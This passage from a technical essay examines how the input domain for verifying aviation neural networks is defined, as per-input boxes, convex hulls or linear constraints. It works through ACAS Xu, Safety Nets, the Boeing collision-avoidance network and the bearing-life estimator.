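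However, someone with that much access doesn't need a counterexample. They could send the network consistent but false data about the aircraft's surroundings, and it would respond correctly to a situation that doesn't exist. The remedy is to protect the data link, which is a security requirement, not a property of the network.

Counterexamples matter more when the attacker can make only limited changes. EASA gives the example of someone who projects images onto a runway so that a landing system warns the pilot about an object. For small changes like those in the digit experiment, EASA suggests that developers could use solvers to simulate an attacker and add the resulting inputs to the training data. The verified set should then contain every input this attacker could produce, even if none of them would occur naturally.

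### Choosing a domain to fit the proof

Any network satisfies any property on the set of inputs for which its output is acceptable. If a developer declares that set to be the domain, the proof always succeeds. In the first section, narrowing the toy network's input range turned a failed property into a proved one without making the network any safer.

Tools such as *LEVIS*, a framework from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, can help find such sets by searching for a region of inputs that contains no adversarial examples. Developers can use it legitimately to compare models or to design a controller that stays in the safe region. But they could also use it to choose an ODD after the fact.

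EASA's guidance allows the ODD to be narrower than the OD, covering only the area where the model performs as required, and lets developers stop refining the ODD once the model reaches its performance targets. Narrowing the ODD can be sensible, for example to exclude heavy rain if a network performs badly in it.

Whether narrowing the ODD is a good reason to dismiss a counterexample depends on whether it changes how people operate the system. Suppose a network steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline, and the verifier can prove that the aircraft stays there in crosswinds up to 12 knots but finds a counterexample at 15. The airline wants to taxi in winds up to 20 knots. If the developer sets the ODD limit at 12 knots and the pilots take over in stronger winds, the proof covers every case in which the network is in control, though the pilots have more work. If the developer changes the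 limit in the document and nobody tells the pilots, the evidence no longer includes the counterexample, but the network could still be steering in a 15-knot crosswind and leave the centreline.

This objection doesn't apply if the network operates only within the narrow domain used for verification. But a verifier can't establish that, so someone has to check separately that the restriction holds in operation.

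### Does a second requirement solve the problem?

The main reply moves out-of-domain inputs into a requirement of their own. Let $F$ be the set of abnormal inputs that the system has to handle, and let $Y_F$ be the outputs that are acceptable for them, which may be less demanding than $Y$. The second requirement is

$$\text{for all } x \in F:\quad N(x) \in Y_F.$$

In the sensor example, $F$ could contain every pair in which the second sensor reads 0. The engineer might accept an output of up to 0.5 for these pairs, since a temporary overshoot is better than no output. The network's output for them is the larger of 0 and $x_1 - 0.3$, which exceeds 0.5 whenever $x_1$ is above 0.8. So (1, 0) breaks the second requirement but not the first.

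This answers the objections about leaving the domain and about broken sensors reasonably well. Engineers can list the ways a sensor might fail and decide what should happen in each case. They can also put the second requirement on the whole system instead of the network, for example by having a runtime monitor reject the input and hand over to a simpler controller.

The reply is weaker when an attacker controls the inputs. An attacker who can set every input to any value within its range can reach the whole box, so $F$ has to be the whole box. The developer then has to deal with all the counterexamples that a narrower domain was supposed to remove, although $Y_F$ may rule out some of them.

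It does little to close the gap between the human description and the network. People still have to write $F$ down, and if they can't define a daylight picture for a verifier, they can't define an abnormal one either. The 2015 paper on airborne electronics calls robustness verification "conceptually simple" once the reasonable set of abnormal conditions has been established, but for a camera, establishing that set is the hard part. EASA seems to recognise this, because its adversarial test cases are explicitly not based on requirements and are meant to find problems that nobody thought to write a requirement about. This is hard to reconcile with the DO-178C rule that every test must be based on a requirement.

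A second requirement guards against deliberate narrowing only if $D$ and $F$ together contain every input that can reach the network. Then a developer who removes the 15-knot crosswind from $D$ has to put it in $F$ and specify what should happen. The developer may still benefit, because $Y_F$ is easier to satisfy, but a certification authority can see how often the system would depend on its fallback. Without that condition, the developer can say that a counterexample belongs to some other requirement when no such requirement exists, which leaves the problem unsolved.

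### Which counterexamples are meaningless?

Much of the disagreement comes from using "outside the domain" for inputs that have little in common.

| Counterexample | Example | Does it break the network's requirement? | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | An aircraft is further from a route than from a point on that route | No | Exclude all such inputs with a rule |
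| Possible but not permitted | A daytime shuttle is still driving after dark | No | Enforce the limit and specify a fallback |
| Permitted but absent from the data | A building site is unlike any in the earthquake records | Yes | Fix the network or restrict its use |

A counterexample is "meaningless" only if it is physically impossible and the network could never receive it as input. A rule about the world, such as the one about the route, may not hold for measurements. If two instruments measure the distances, small errors could make the distance to the route come out slightly larger, and the developer has to allow for that.

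Liu is right that a counterexample that is possible but not permitted doesn't show that the network fails its requirement. But it shows what the network would do if the limit failed, so it matters for the safety of the system. If the network would only stop the shuttle after dark, a simple safeguard may be enough, but if it would fail to detect pedestrians, the developer needs strong evidence that the shuttle can't be out at night.

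A counterexample that the ODD permits counts fully, even if it is absent from the data. EASA uses "edge case" for a rare value of one ODD parameter and "corner case" for a situation that is rare on at least two parameters. It expects developers to check both when they verify stability across the ODD. Training data are likely to contain few such cases, so an input's absence from the data is a poor reason to ignore a failure on it.

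However, EASA's vocabulary doesn't separate cases that can't happen from cases that aren't allowed. Its definition of "infeasible corner case" covers any corner case outside the intended function, including ones that could happen, even though the name suggests they can't.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful rule for deciding which combinations of conditions to test. Developers remove a combination only if it is provably infeasible or non-critical, and keep it if they are unsure. They may exclude combinations that are merely very unlikely only if the certification authority agrees. On VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that recommends climbs and descents, the method removed about 60% of the combinations.

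A verifier would need a stricter version of this rule, because whether a situation is "non-critical" depends on the property being verified. Two aircraft that are 1,500 feet apart in altitude and two seconds from their closest approach can't collide, so a test for collisions can leave out this situation. But the situation can occur, and a needless order to descend could violate a requirement about false alarms.

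Liu's argument does not exclude permitted inputs that are missing from the data, but developers often draw the ODD from the training data, which can exclude them. A combination that nobody has recorded then looks the same as one that is physically impossible, and the developer may discard both.

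## Drawing the domain as a range for each input

The simplest way to draw a domain is as a box. For $n$ inputs with lower bounds $l_i$ and upper bounds $u_i$, it is

$$X = \{x : l_i \le x_i \le u_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n\}.$$

For ACAS Xu, giving a range for each of the five inputs takes ten numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each. Pagetti (2023), who helped design a backup for the ACAS Xu networks, describes the networks' ODD as "pre-defined ranges of inputs".

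Engineers have good reason to use boxes, which practically every verifier accepts because they suit the arithmetic of bound propagation. To find the largest value of a weighted sum over a box, the verifier takes the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative one. For a set with slanted sides, it would have to solve an optimisation problem instead. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* gives α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers, its input set as two lists of bounds, and the verifier can split the box further itself.

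A box is also easy to enforce in service, because a runtime monitor needs only two comparisons per input to accept exactly the inputs that the verifier covered. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, rely on such range checks to detect inputs outside the ODD. If every range is right, the box contains the whole true domain, so a proof over the box holds throughout permitted operation. However, the box also includes the extra combinations that Liu objects to.

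Cofer thinks certification could start with domains like this. In the 2023 talk, Cofer suggested that even the most critical avionics functions could use a network if its ODD is "simple", meaning that its inputs are a small number of well-defined sensor values, each with a minimum and a maximum, rather than images.

### Where the ranges come from

Some ranges follow from geometry or physics, such as the interval from −π to π for an angle. Others come from a standard or a specification. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center compared their ranges with the standards for ACAS Xu. Those standards cover speeds up to 600 knots and require the system to track a head-on intruder from 14 nautical miles away. The table also includes the MathWorks box.

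| Input | MathWorks | Christensen and colleagues | ACAS Xu standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | 0 to 56,000 | up to about 85,000 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | 200 only | 0 to about 1,013 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | 200 only | 0 to about 1,013 |

Compared with the standard, the MathWorks box goes too high in both speed ranges, and its distance range is too narrow. A box can therefore include inputs outside the domain while also leaving out inputs inside it. A proof over this box would not cover an intruder 70,000 feet away.

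The other common source is the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data. The highest value in a sample is usually below the highest possible value, and the lowest is usually above the lowest possible value, so these ranges tend to be too narrow. Suppose there are 999 recorded encounters, and the next one comes from the same conditions. For any one input, the new value is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a new maximum and the same chance of being a new minimum. With five inputs, the chance that at least one falls outside its range can be as high as 1%.

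That is the favourable case. If all the recordings come from one summer, the first winter flight may leave the box much more often than that. A single faulty reading can also stretch a range far beyond any real value. The engineer can widen the ranges by a margin, but can't tell from the data alone how large it should be.

### Properties written as small boxes

Katz and colleagues also used boxes for the ten properties they checked on the ACAS Xu prototype in 2017. Most of these boxes are small regions of the full domain. Here are two of them.

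| | Property 2 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Distant, much slower intruder | Intruder directly ahead and approaching |
| Distance (feet) | at least 55,948 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Angle to intruder (radians) | any | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's relative heading (radians) | any | at least 3.10 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | at least 1,145 | at least 980 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | at most 60 | at least 960 |
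| Requirement | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | "Clear of conflict" never has the best score |

Reluplex proved property 3 on all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tried, in just under eight hours total. The input box for property 3 takes up about one 40-millionth of the full domain. Property 7 requires that one network never advise a strong turn anywhere in the full domain, and Reluplex timed out on it.

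Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues decided this was acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The property applies only when the own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second (about 678 knots) or more. If the 600-knot limit in the standard applies, all 35 counterexamples lie outside the domain, which is another reason to dismiss them.

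The standard dates from 2020, so Katz and colleagues could not have used it. Under the same limit, their proofs of property 1 on 41 networks cover no permitted encounter, because property 1 has the same input ranges as property 2. Only about 3% of property 3's box lies within the speed limits, but the proof covers the whole box, including that part.

The choice of networks is also part of the domain. Katz and colleagues left three networks out of property 3. MathWorks' 2026 *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* included them and found that all three violate it. These networks handle encounters in which the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least another 60 seconds. At the speeds in property 3, the two aircraft pass each other in less than one second, so "clear of conflict" is a reasonable answer. MathWorks also proved property 1 for all 45 networks, including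 four on which Reluplex had run out of time, by cutting the box into smaller and smaller pieces.

### Cutting the whole domain into cells

The same technique can cover the entire ODD. MathWorks took the network for aircraft with no vertical separation and a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", and divided the range of each of its five inputs into 12 intervals, giving 248,832 cells. Each cell spans about 5,063 feet in distance, 30 degrees in both angles, and 92 and 100 feet per second in the two speeds. For every cell, the program looked up the advisory at the centre and then tried to prove that the network gives that advisory everywhere in the cell. MathWorks calls a cell stable if the network does so.

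The run took 16 seconds. It proved 88,334 cells stable, or 35.5% of the domain, and left 160,498 unproven. It reported no violations. In every proved cell, the advisory was "clear of conflict".

None of the proofs involves a turn, so they cover only the part of the domain where the network tells the aircraft to carry on. They also show only that the advisory is constant. To show that it is correct, the engineer would have to supply the right advisory for each cell.

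The absence of violations is no evidence of robustness, because the method could not have reported one. MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* explains that the function returns "violated" only if the network gives a wrong advisory throughout the cell. The right advisory was defined as whatever the network gave at the cell's centre, so the network was right for at least one point in every cell.

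### Why unproven does not mean unsafe

A cell can remain unproven because the verifier's bounds are too loose, as in the toy network, or because the advisory really changes somewhere in the cell.

MathWorks demonstrates both with an intruder 15,000 feet away on the left, for which the network advises a weak right turn. With an uncertainty of 3% in the two aircraft's speeds, the verifier proves that this advisory never changes. With 8%, it returns "unproven". But when MathWorks splits the intruder's speed range into two halves, the verifier proves that the advisory stays the same in each half, and therefore across the whole 8% range.

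At 25%, though, a search found an input for which the advisory changes to "clear of conflict". In that input, the own aircraft flies faster than before and the intruder much slower. MathWorks considers this change sensible, because such a slow intruder is no longer a threat.

No useful collision-avoidance network could have every cell proved stable. Neighbouring cells share the inputs on their common face, so if both are stable, they must have the same advisory. If all 248,832 cells were stable, the network would give one advisory for the whole domain. No verifier can prove the cells that contain a change of advisory, and the engineer can only make them smaller.

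Smaller cells take much more computation, because halving the width of every cell in all five inputs multiplies the number of cells by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. Cells about 0.01 radians (half a degree) wide in the angles require dividing each angle's range into 628 slices. With 628 slices for all five inputs, there would be almost 10<sup>14</sup> cells, which would take about 200 years at the speed of the MathWorks run. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For the runway camera with its 32,768 pixels, halving every range once would produce 2<sup>32,768</sup> cells.

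Splitting only the cells that remain unproven, much as Clavière does at Collins, reduces the number of cells to check. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Network Using Adaptive Mesh* holds the distance and both speeds constant and varies only the two angles. The program examined 45,565 cells and proved 99.0% of this slice stable. A uniform grid of similar fineness would have needed about 394,000 cells. All five advisories appear in the proved part, and the remaining 1% contains the boundaries between them. The program also found a small pocket of "strong right" enclosed by "weak right" and "clear of conflict", which MathWorks says may need further analysis or retraining. The result covers only a two-dimensional slice of a five-dimensional domain, for one of 45 networks.

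### Inputs on either side of a cell wall

Engineers may also want to know that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the network's scores, anywhere in the domain. MathWorks calls this global stability, and proofs about separate cells are not enough to establish it. If a single input's range is split into cells from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, the values 0.99 and 1.01 are close together but in different cells, so no single cell's bound limits the difference between their scores.

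A second grid, shifted by half a cell, has a cell from 0.5 to 1.5 that contains both values. Any two values less than half a cell apart share a cell in at least one of the two grids. With five inputs, each input can need either the original or the shifted slices, so covering every combination takes 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, grids.

MathWorks ran this check in eight minutes. The resulting bound allows the scores of two inputs in the same cell to differ by as much as 205,590, which is far too loose to be useful when the threshold for a score in property 1 is 1,500. The program also seems to contain a mistake. The text describes shifts of half a cell, but the printed code shifts by a whole cell, so the shifted cells land exactly on the original ones and pairs such as 0.99 and 1.01 remain unchecked.

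Even a correct version would miss the place directly behind the aircraft, where an intruder's angle is both π and −π. Two almost identical encounters there can lie in cells at opposite ends of the box, and no shifted grid puts them in the same cell.

### Storing an answer where the proof fails

A Safety Net uses stored answers instead of the network in unproven cells. The lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks replaced serves as the specification. The developer compares the network with the table, cell by cell, and stores the table's answer wherever the proof fails. In flight, the system first checks whether the current input falls in a stored cell. If it does, the system returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it runs the network. Unproven cells take up some memory, but the aircraft no longer depends on unverified behaviour in them.

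*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) introduced this design. The corners of each cell are neighbouring entries in the lookup table, and a cell passes if every advisory the network can give inside it matches one the table gives at a corner. DeepPoly, a fast bound-propagation tool, checked the cells first, and slower complete solvers then checked those it left undecided. Dividing up all five inputs would have produced about 37 billion cells, so the researchers fixed the speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only aircraft with no vertical separation. This left 304,000 cells in distance and the two angles.

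In 2026 Christensen and colleagues published a version that checks only the grid points. It uses HCAS, a simplified open-source relative of ACAS Xu, with 40 networks and 53,792 grid points per network. The networks agree with the table at 99.65% of the points on average, and the system stores the correct answers for the rest, so it matches the table at every grid point. The whole system takes up 4.76 mebibytes, whereas the ACAS Xu table needs at least 4 gibibytes.

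The two versions differ in what they guarantee between the points. In the 2021 version, the proof covers the whole continuous cell. If the table gives the same advisory at every corner, the network must give that advisory everywhere inside. If the advisories differ between corners, the network may give any of them at any point in the cell.

The 2026 version proves nothing about the network between grid points, because the system rounds every input to the nearest grid point before the network receives it. With grid points at 5,000 and 7,000 feet, for example, the system treats an intruder at 5,900 feet as if it were at 5,000. Cofer had listed this kind of rounding as an option for low-complexity systems. It makes the output completely predictable, but the advisory for 5,000 feet may not be the right one for 5,900. The original tables interpolate between their entries, and MathWorks' *Verify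 and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* warns that a poor interpolation scheme can lead to collisions. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of 100% correct outputs applies to the grid, and they leave continuous coverage to future work.

The 2021 guarantee seems more useful than the 2026 one for a system whose sensors report continuous values, but both guarantees depend on constant speeds. In the 2026 version, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, so a strict range check on speed would reject nearly every real encounter. Christensen and colleagues present their result as a demonstration of the method. They estimate that a grid over the full ACAS Xu ranges would have about 1.2 billion points for each network.

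### A network without a table

Safety Nets need a complete table of correct answers, and most networks don't have one. *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) examined the Boeing network from Cofer's talk, which had learned by trial and error in simulated encounters and had already flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft. The network receives eight inputs, including the intruder's distance, angle and relative heading and the aircraft's position relative to its planned route, and it chooses a turn of up to 3 degrees per second. The input ranges came from the simulation, in which aircraft flew at 50 to 70 metres per second and had to stay at least 2,000 metres apart. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, searched boxes within these ranges, with one added constraint for inputs that depend on each other.

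Without a table, the researchers had to write down what they expected the network to do in six encounters, such as a head-on approach and an intruder overtaking from behind. The network did not behave as expected in five of them. It was also unstable in places. Near one test point, changing the scaled inputs by 0.02 was enough to change its output from a strong left turn to a right turn.

The most serious finding concerns the minimum distance. Liu and colleagues considered the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart and asked whether the network's next turn would bring them closer. Suppose both fly at the same speed and the intruder is on the right. If $\psi$ is the angle by which the intruder's heading points further right than the own aircraft's, and $\omega$ is the rate at which the own aircraft turns right, the distance shrinks over the next time step $\Delta t$ when

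$$\omega\,\Delta t > \psi.$$

The aircraft come closer if the own aircraft turns towards the intruder by more than the intruder is already pointing away. The network can change the heading by at most 3 degrees in each one-second time step, so the researchers looked only at relative headings between −3 and 3 degrees, where the network's choice determines whether the aircraft come closer. They sampled intruder angles from 0 to 180 degrees and, at every angle, found a violation in which the network could have kept the aircraft from coming closer but didn't.

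These counterexamples are hard to dismiss as outside the domain, because two aircraft flying almost parallel, at the same speed and 2,000 metres apart, is an ordinary situation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the simulation rarely produced it, so the network was trained on too few examples of it. Each value was well within its range, and only the combination was rare. A box includes such combinations automatically, whereas a set that follows the training data more closely might have left this one out. That counts in favour of the box, although Liu later argued against using one.

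## Drawing the domain as constraints that link the inputs

A box ignores correlations between inputs, such as the one between altitude and outside temperature on an aircraft. Liu instead proposes the convex hull of the data, which can capture some of these correlations.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. The convex hull of a collection of points is the smallest convex set that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, its outline is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. The box around the same points is also convex, so it contains the hull. Switching from the box to the hull can therefore remove counterexamples but never add any.

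Liu reports that the hull was effective in case studies on industrial-scale aerospace networks. The talk's abstract gives no figures, so it doesn't show how many counterexamples the hull removed or how many real inputs it left out.

### Faces and corners

A survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), describes two ways to write down a set with flat faces, called a polytope. One way is to list the faces. Each face corresponds to a linear inequality, and the set contains every $x$ that satisfies all of them:

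$$Ax \le b.$$

Each row of $A$, with the matching entry of $b$, gives one inequality. A box already has this form, with one input per row. To link inputs, the engineer adds rows that involve more than one input.

The other way is to list the corners, $v_1$ to $v_k$. Every point in the set is a weighted average of them:

$$x = \lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k = 1.$$

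A linear layer can compute this average, since it only takes multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. So the engineer can put a linear layer in front of the unchanged network $N$, using a weight matrix $V$ whose columns are the corners. The verifier then analyses $N(V\lambda)$ and searches over the $\lambda_i$ instead of $x$.

Take the two sensors whose readings lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.2. In the first form, their domain is

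$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \\ 1 \\ 0.2 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first four rows are the box, and the last two limit the difference between the readings. In the second form, the six corners (0, 0), (0.2, 0), (1, 0.8), (1, 1), (0.8, 1) and (0, 0.2) become the columns of

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 & 1 & 1 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 & 1 & 1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

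For example, weights of 0.5 on (0.2, 0) and 0.5 on (1, 0.8) give the point (0.6, 0.4).

The verifier found a violation at (1, 0) when it searched the box. That point breaks the fifth inequality, because the readings differ by 1, and no weighted average of the hull's corners produces it. At every corner, $x_1 - x_2$ is at most 0.2, and a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. So $x_1 - x_2 - 0.3$ is never positive in the hull, and the verifier proves the requirement.

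The corner form works only if the verifier enforces the rule that the weights sum to 1. A tool that accepts only boxes would let each weight range from 0 to 1 independently. Setting all six to 1 would then give the point (3, 3), far outside the domain. In this example the proof would still hold, because the largest possible difference would be 0.4, which puts the output exactly at its limit of 0.1. With a limit of 0.05, the tool would return an impossible counterexample such as (1.2, 0.8).

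### What verifiers do with the constraints

Liu says that leading tools can support the hull "natively", which is clearly true of some. Marabou lets users define arbitrary linear properties, according to Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, and the verifier in *PEREGRiNN* (2020) takes any convex polytope as its input set.

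Support also depends on VNN-LIB, the file format for queries at VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, write that the new version has the same arithmetic operations as the old one, which seems to contradict this. But they also explain that version 1.0 had no formal syntax and that tools implemented incompatible variants of it, so perhaps only some tools accepted sums of inputs. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, in which the fifth inequality becomes:

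`(assert (<= (- X[0] X[1]) 0.2))`

Engineers have also worked around the old format by changing the network. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a taxiing-aircraft controller whose acceptable outputs depend on its inputs. The engineers who proposed the benchmark added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer, so that the query could refer to them. The same method works for a domain, with the verifier searching the box for a point whose output breaks the requirement and whose copied inputs satisfy $Ax \le b$.

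A verifier may accept a constraint but gain little from it. Bound propagation is fastest on boxes, so one technique in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), called relaxed clipping, replaces the region that satisfies the constraints with the tightest box around it. For the two sensors, that box is the original square, which still contains (1, 0). The constraint helps once the verifier cuts the range of $x_1$ into slices. For $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, $x_2$ must be at least 0.2, so the readings differ by at most 0.4 and the output is at most 0.1. Five slices of this width are enough to prove the requirement.

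Exact calculations avoid this loss but can take far longer. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) compares exact bounds on a polytope with a fast approximation. Both verified every test instance, but the exact bounds took an average of 823.3 seconds and the approximation took 1.0 second.

### Gaps, curves and outliers

A hull drawn around separate groups of data also covers the gaps between them. Suppose a network runs only while an aircraft is taxiing or cruising, and the recordings cluster around 20 knots on the ground and 450 knots at 35,000 feet. The hull includes the midpoint, 235 knots at 17,500 feet, although the network is switched off during the climb. The engineer can avoid this by drawing one hull for taxiing and another for cruising. A single VNN-LIB query can cover both hulls by joining them with "or".

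Splitting the hull is a mistake if the gap exists only because nobody recorded the inputs in it. The Boeing network failed when two aircraft flew almost parallel, a situation its training simulation probably rarely produced. A single hull would probably have included that situation, because it lies between converging and diverging encounters. To cut out a gap, an engineer therefore needs a reason from outside the data, such as the switch that turns the network off.

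Curved relationships cause a similar problem. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that convex polytopes give a clean representation but cannot model nonlinear domains. For example, engineers often give a network an angle as two inputs, its sine and its cosine. Every real angle lies on a circle of radius 1, but the circle's convex hull is the whole disc, including the centre, which corresponds to no angle. Twelve hulls that each cover 30 degrees would stay within 0.034 of the circle. A network with two such angles would need 144 combinations of hulls, and one with three would need 1,728.

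A single outlier can greatly enlarge a hull. If the two-sensor data includes a faulty recording of (1, 0), the hull grows from 36% of the square to 68% and again contains every violation in the square. The box around the data doesn't change, since (1, 0) was already one of its corners. But deleting outliers automatically is risky. If the readings really can differ by 0.45 in cold weather, a recording of (0.7, 0.25) would look like an outlier among data from a warm hangar, even though it is the recording the engineer most needs to keep.

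### Many inputs

The number of faces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. With 30 inputs, the hull of the 60 points at +1 and −1 on each axis has 2<sup>30</sup> faces, so the inequality form would need more than a billion rows, while the corner form needs only 60 weights. For a box with 30 inputs, the inequality form is much smaller, because the box has 60 faces and more than a billion corners.

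Recorded data come as points, so the corner form is the natural choice. But when there are many inputs, almost every recording can be a corner of the hull, so with 50,000 recordings the verifier might have to search over 50,000 weights. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) and Stefani and colleagues both consider hulls for measuring test coverage and say that they scale poorly. Stefani and colleagues add that a hull does not reflect how densely the data fill it.

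A more serious limit concerns new inputs. With 1,000 recordings spread evenly over the two-sensor domain, the hull of the recordings would cover about 98% of it. This breaks down in high dimension, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) show in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones approaches 1 if

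$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and approaches 0 if $N$ is smaller than that. For 100 inputs, the threshold is about 11 trillion recordings. The theorem describes a limit, so this number is only a rough guide.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. In one experiment, they used a trained network to turn each image into 512 features, randomly selected 10, 20 or 30 of them, and measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

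| Pictures | Training pictures | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Varied photographs (ImageNet) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

*Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that classifying images requires significant extrapolation beyond the hull even with 64 features.

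If only 1% of new inputs fall inside the hull, a proof over the hull leaves the other 99% unverified, and a runtime monitor that enforced the hull would reject them.

Liu's argument depends on correlated sensors, and correlation can make the hull easier to fill. According to Balestriero and colleagues, the number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. If 100 readings were exact linear combinations of four quantities, the hull would have only four dimensions, and a moderate number of recordings could fill it. But the relationship has to be linear. When Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a single curve that bends through many dimensions, the number of samples they needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions, even though one variable determined every point. Noise also gives each real sensor reading some variation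 of its own, so the engineer would have to widen the hull by the sensors' error.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied to this work in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. The paper finds that activity in the last hidden layer of typical networks occupies a space with few dimensions, in which most test samples do lie inside the hull of the training set. This is of limited use for choosing a verified set, because a proof that starts at the last hidden layer leaves all the earlier layers unverified. Bonnasse-Gahot also concludes that being inside the hull doesn't seem to be the relevant criterion for whether a network generalises. Balestriero and colleagues agree, since networks perform well on test pictures outside the hull.

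The hull therefore looks most promising for networks with few sensor inputs and roughly linear relationships between them. The runway camera supplies far too many inputs for this approach.

### Constraints from physics and constraints from data

Stefani and colleagues distinguish between relationships that engineers can derive from physical laws and those they have to estimate from data. A verifier can safely exclude inputs that violate a physical law, because they cannot occur. A constraint estimated from data may also exclude inputs that could occur but have not been recorded yet.

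For example, air typically cools by about 2 °C for every 1,000 feet of altitude. If all the recordings come from summer flights, their hull will contain cold air at high altitude and warm air near the ground. A reading of −10 °C at 1,000 feet lies outside it, but the network will receive such readings on winter mornings. More recordings would improve the fit, but even a good fit doesn't show that the excluded inputs are impossible. Stefani and colleagues also warn that a correlation may not be causal, in which case it can disappear when conditions change.

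Engineers still have to check what a physical constraint assumes and what it excludes. For VerticalCAS, Stefani and colleagues assume that the intruder flies level and that the own aircraft climbs or descends by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. A conflict means that the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically. With $\tau$ seconds left until the closest approach, a conflict is possible only if the altitude difference is at most

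$$h_{\max}(\tau) = 100 + 53.3\,\tau \text{ feet.}$$

Ten seconds before the closest approach, this limit is 633 feet. If the intruder can climb and descend just as fast, the limit rises to 1,167 feet, and a verifier that used 633 feet would miss possible conflicts. The constraint suits only properties about collisions, because the encounters it excludes are harmless but can still occur.

Physical limits are often curved, but engineers can approximate them with straight lines. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) did this for regions in which a given advisory is unsafe. Reluplex found 3,957 counterexamples, in about 9% of all queries. Many were at the boundary between two advisories, which the networks had put in slightly the wrong place. To test the approximation, the researchers varied the length of the line segments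 from 0.125 to 2 seconds and compared regions slightly too small with regions slightly too large. Neither change affected the number of counterexamples, which stayed at 1,476 for the networks they tested this way.

After using physics to rule out impossible inputs, the engineer can use the hull to help sort the remaining counterexamples. Those inside it deserve attention first because they resemble combinations of recorded inputs. The engineer can also test a proposed cut by trying to produce the inputs it would exclude. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) does something similar for a runtime monitor that accepts anything inside a box around a network's internal values. It looks for test inputs that reach the corners of the box.

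### The bearing-life estimator

ForMuLA, the joint project of EASA and Collins, shows how engineers wrote the domain for an industrial network. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, and maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate. The network receives readings from a set of sensors at several consecutive time steps, so it has many more inputs than ACAS Xu.

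In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) set out to verify global properties but found it more efficient to check local versions around the points in the test dataset. They wrote the local properties as linear constraints for an existing verifier. The verified set is a collection of small regions around recorded data rather than a single box or hull.

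Collins engineers also turned the estimator into a public benchmark, which Kirov and Rollini (2024) describe in *Benchmark*. The benchmark has three networks of different sizes and three types of property. The ranges below come from Ladner and colleagues.

| Property | Verified set | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40% around a recorded point | The estimate changes only slightly |
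| Monotonicity | Inputs shift by 5% to 20% from a recorded point | The estimate moves only in the expected direction |
| If-then | Certain inputs lie in given ranges | The estimate lies in an expected range |

Kirov and colleagues combined abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes bound propagation, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They conclude that the approach can be applied to this network. EASA adds that the tools must scale better to handle models with many inputs.

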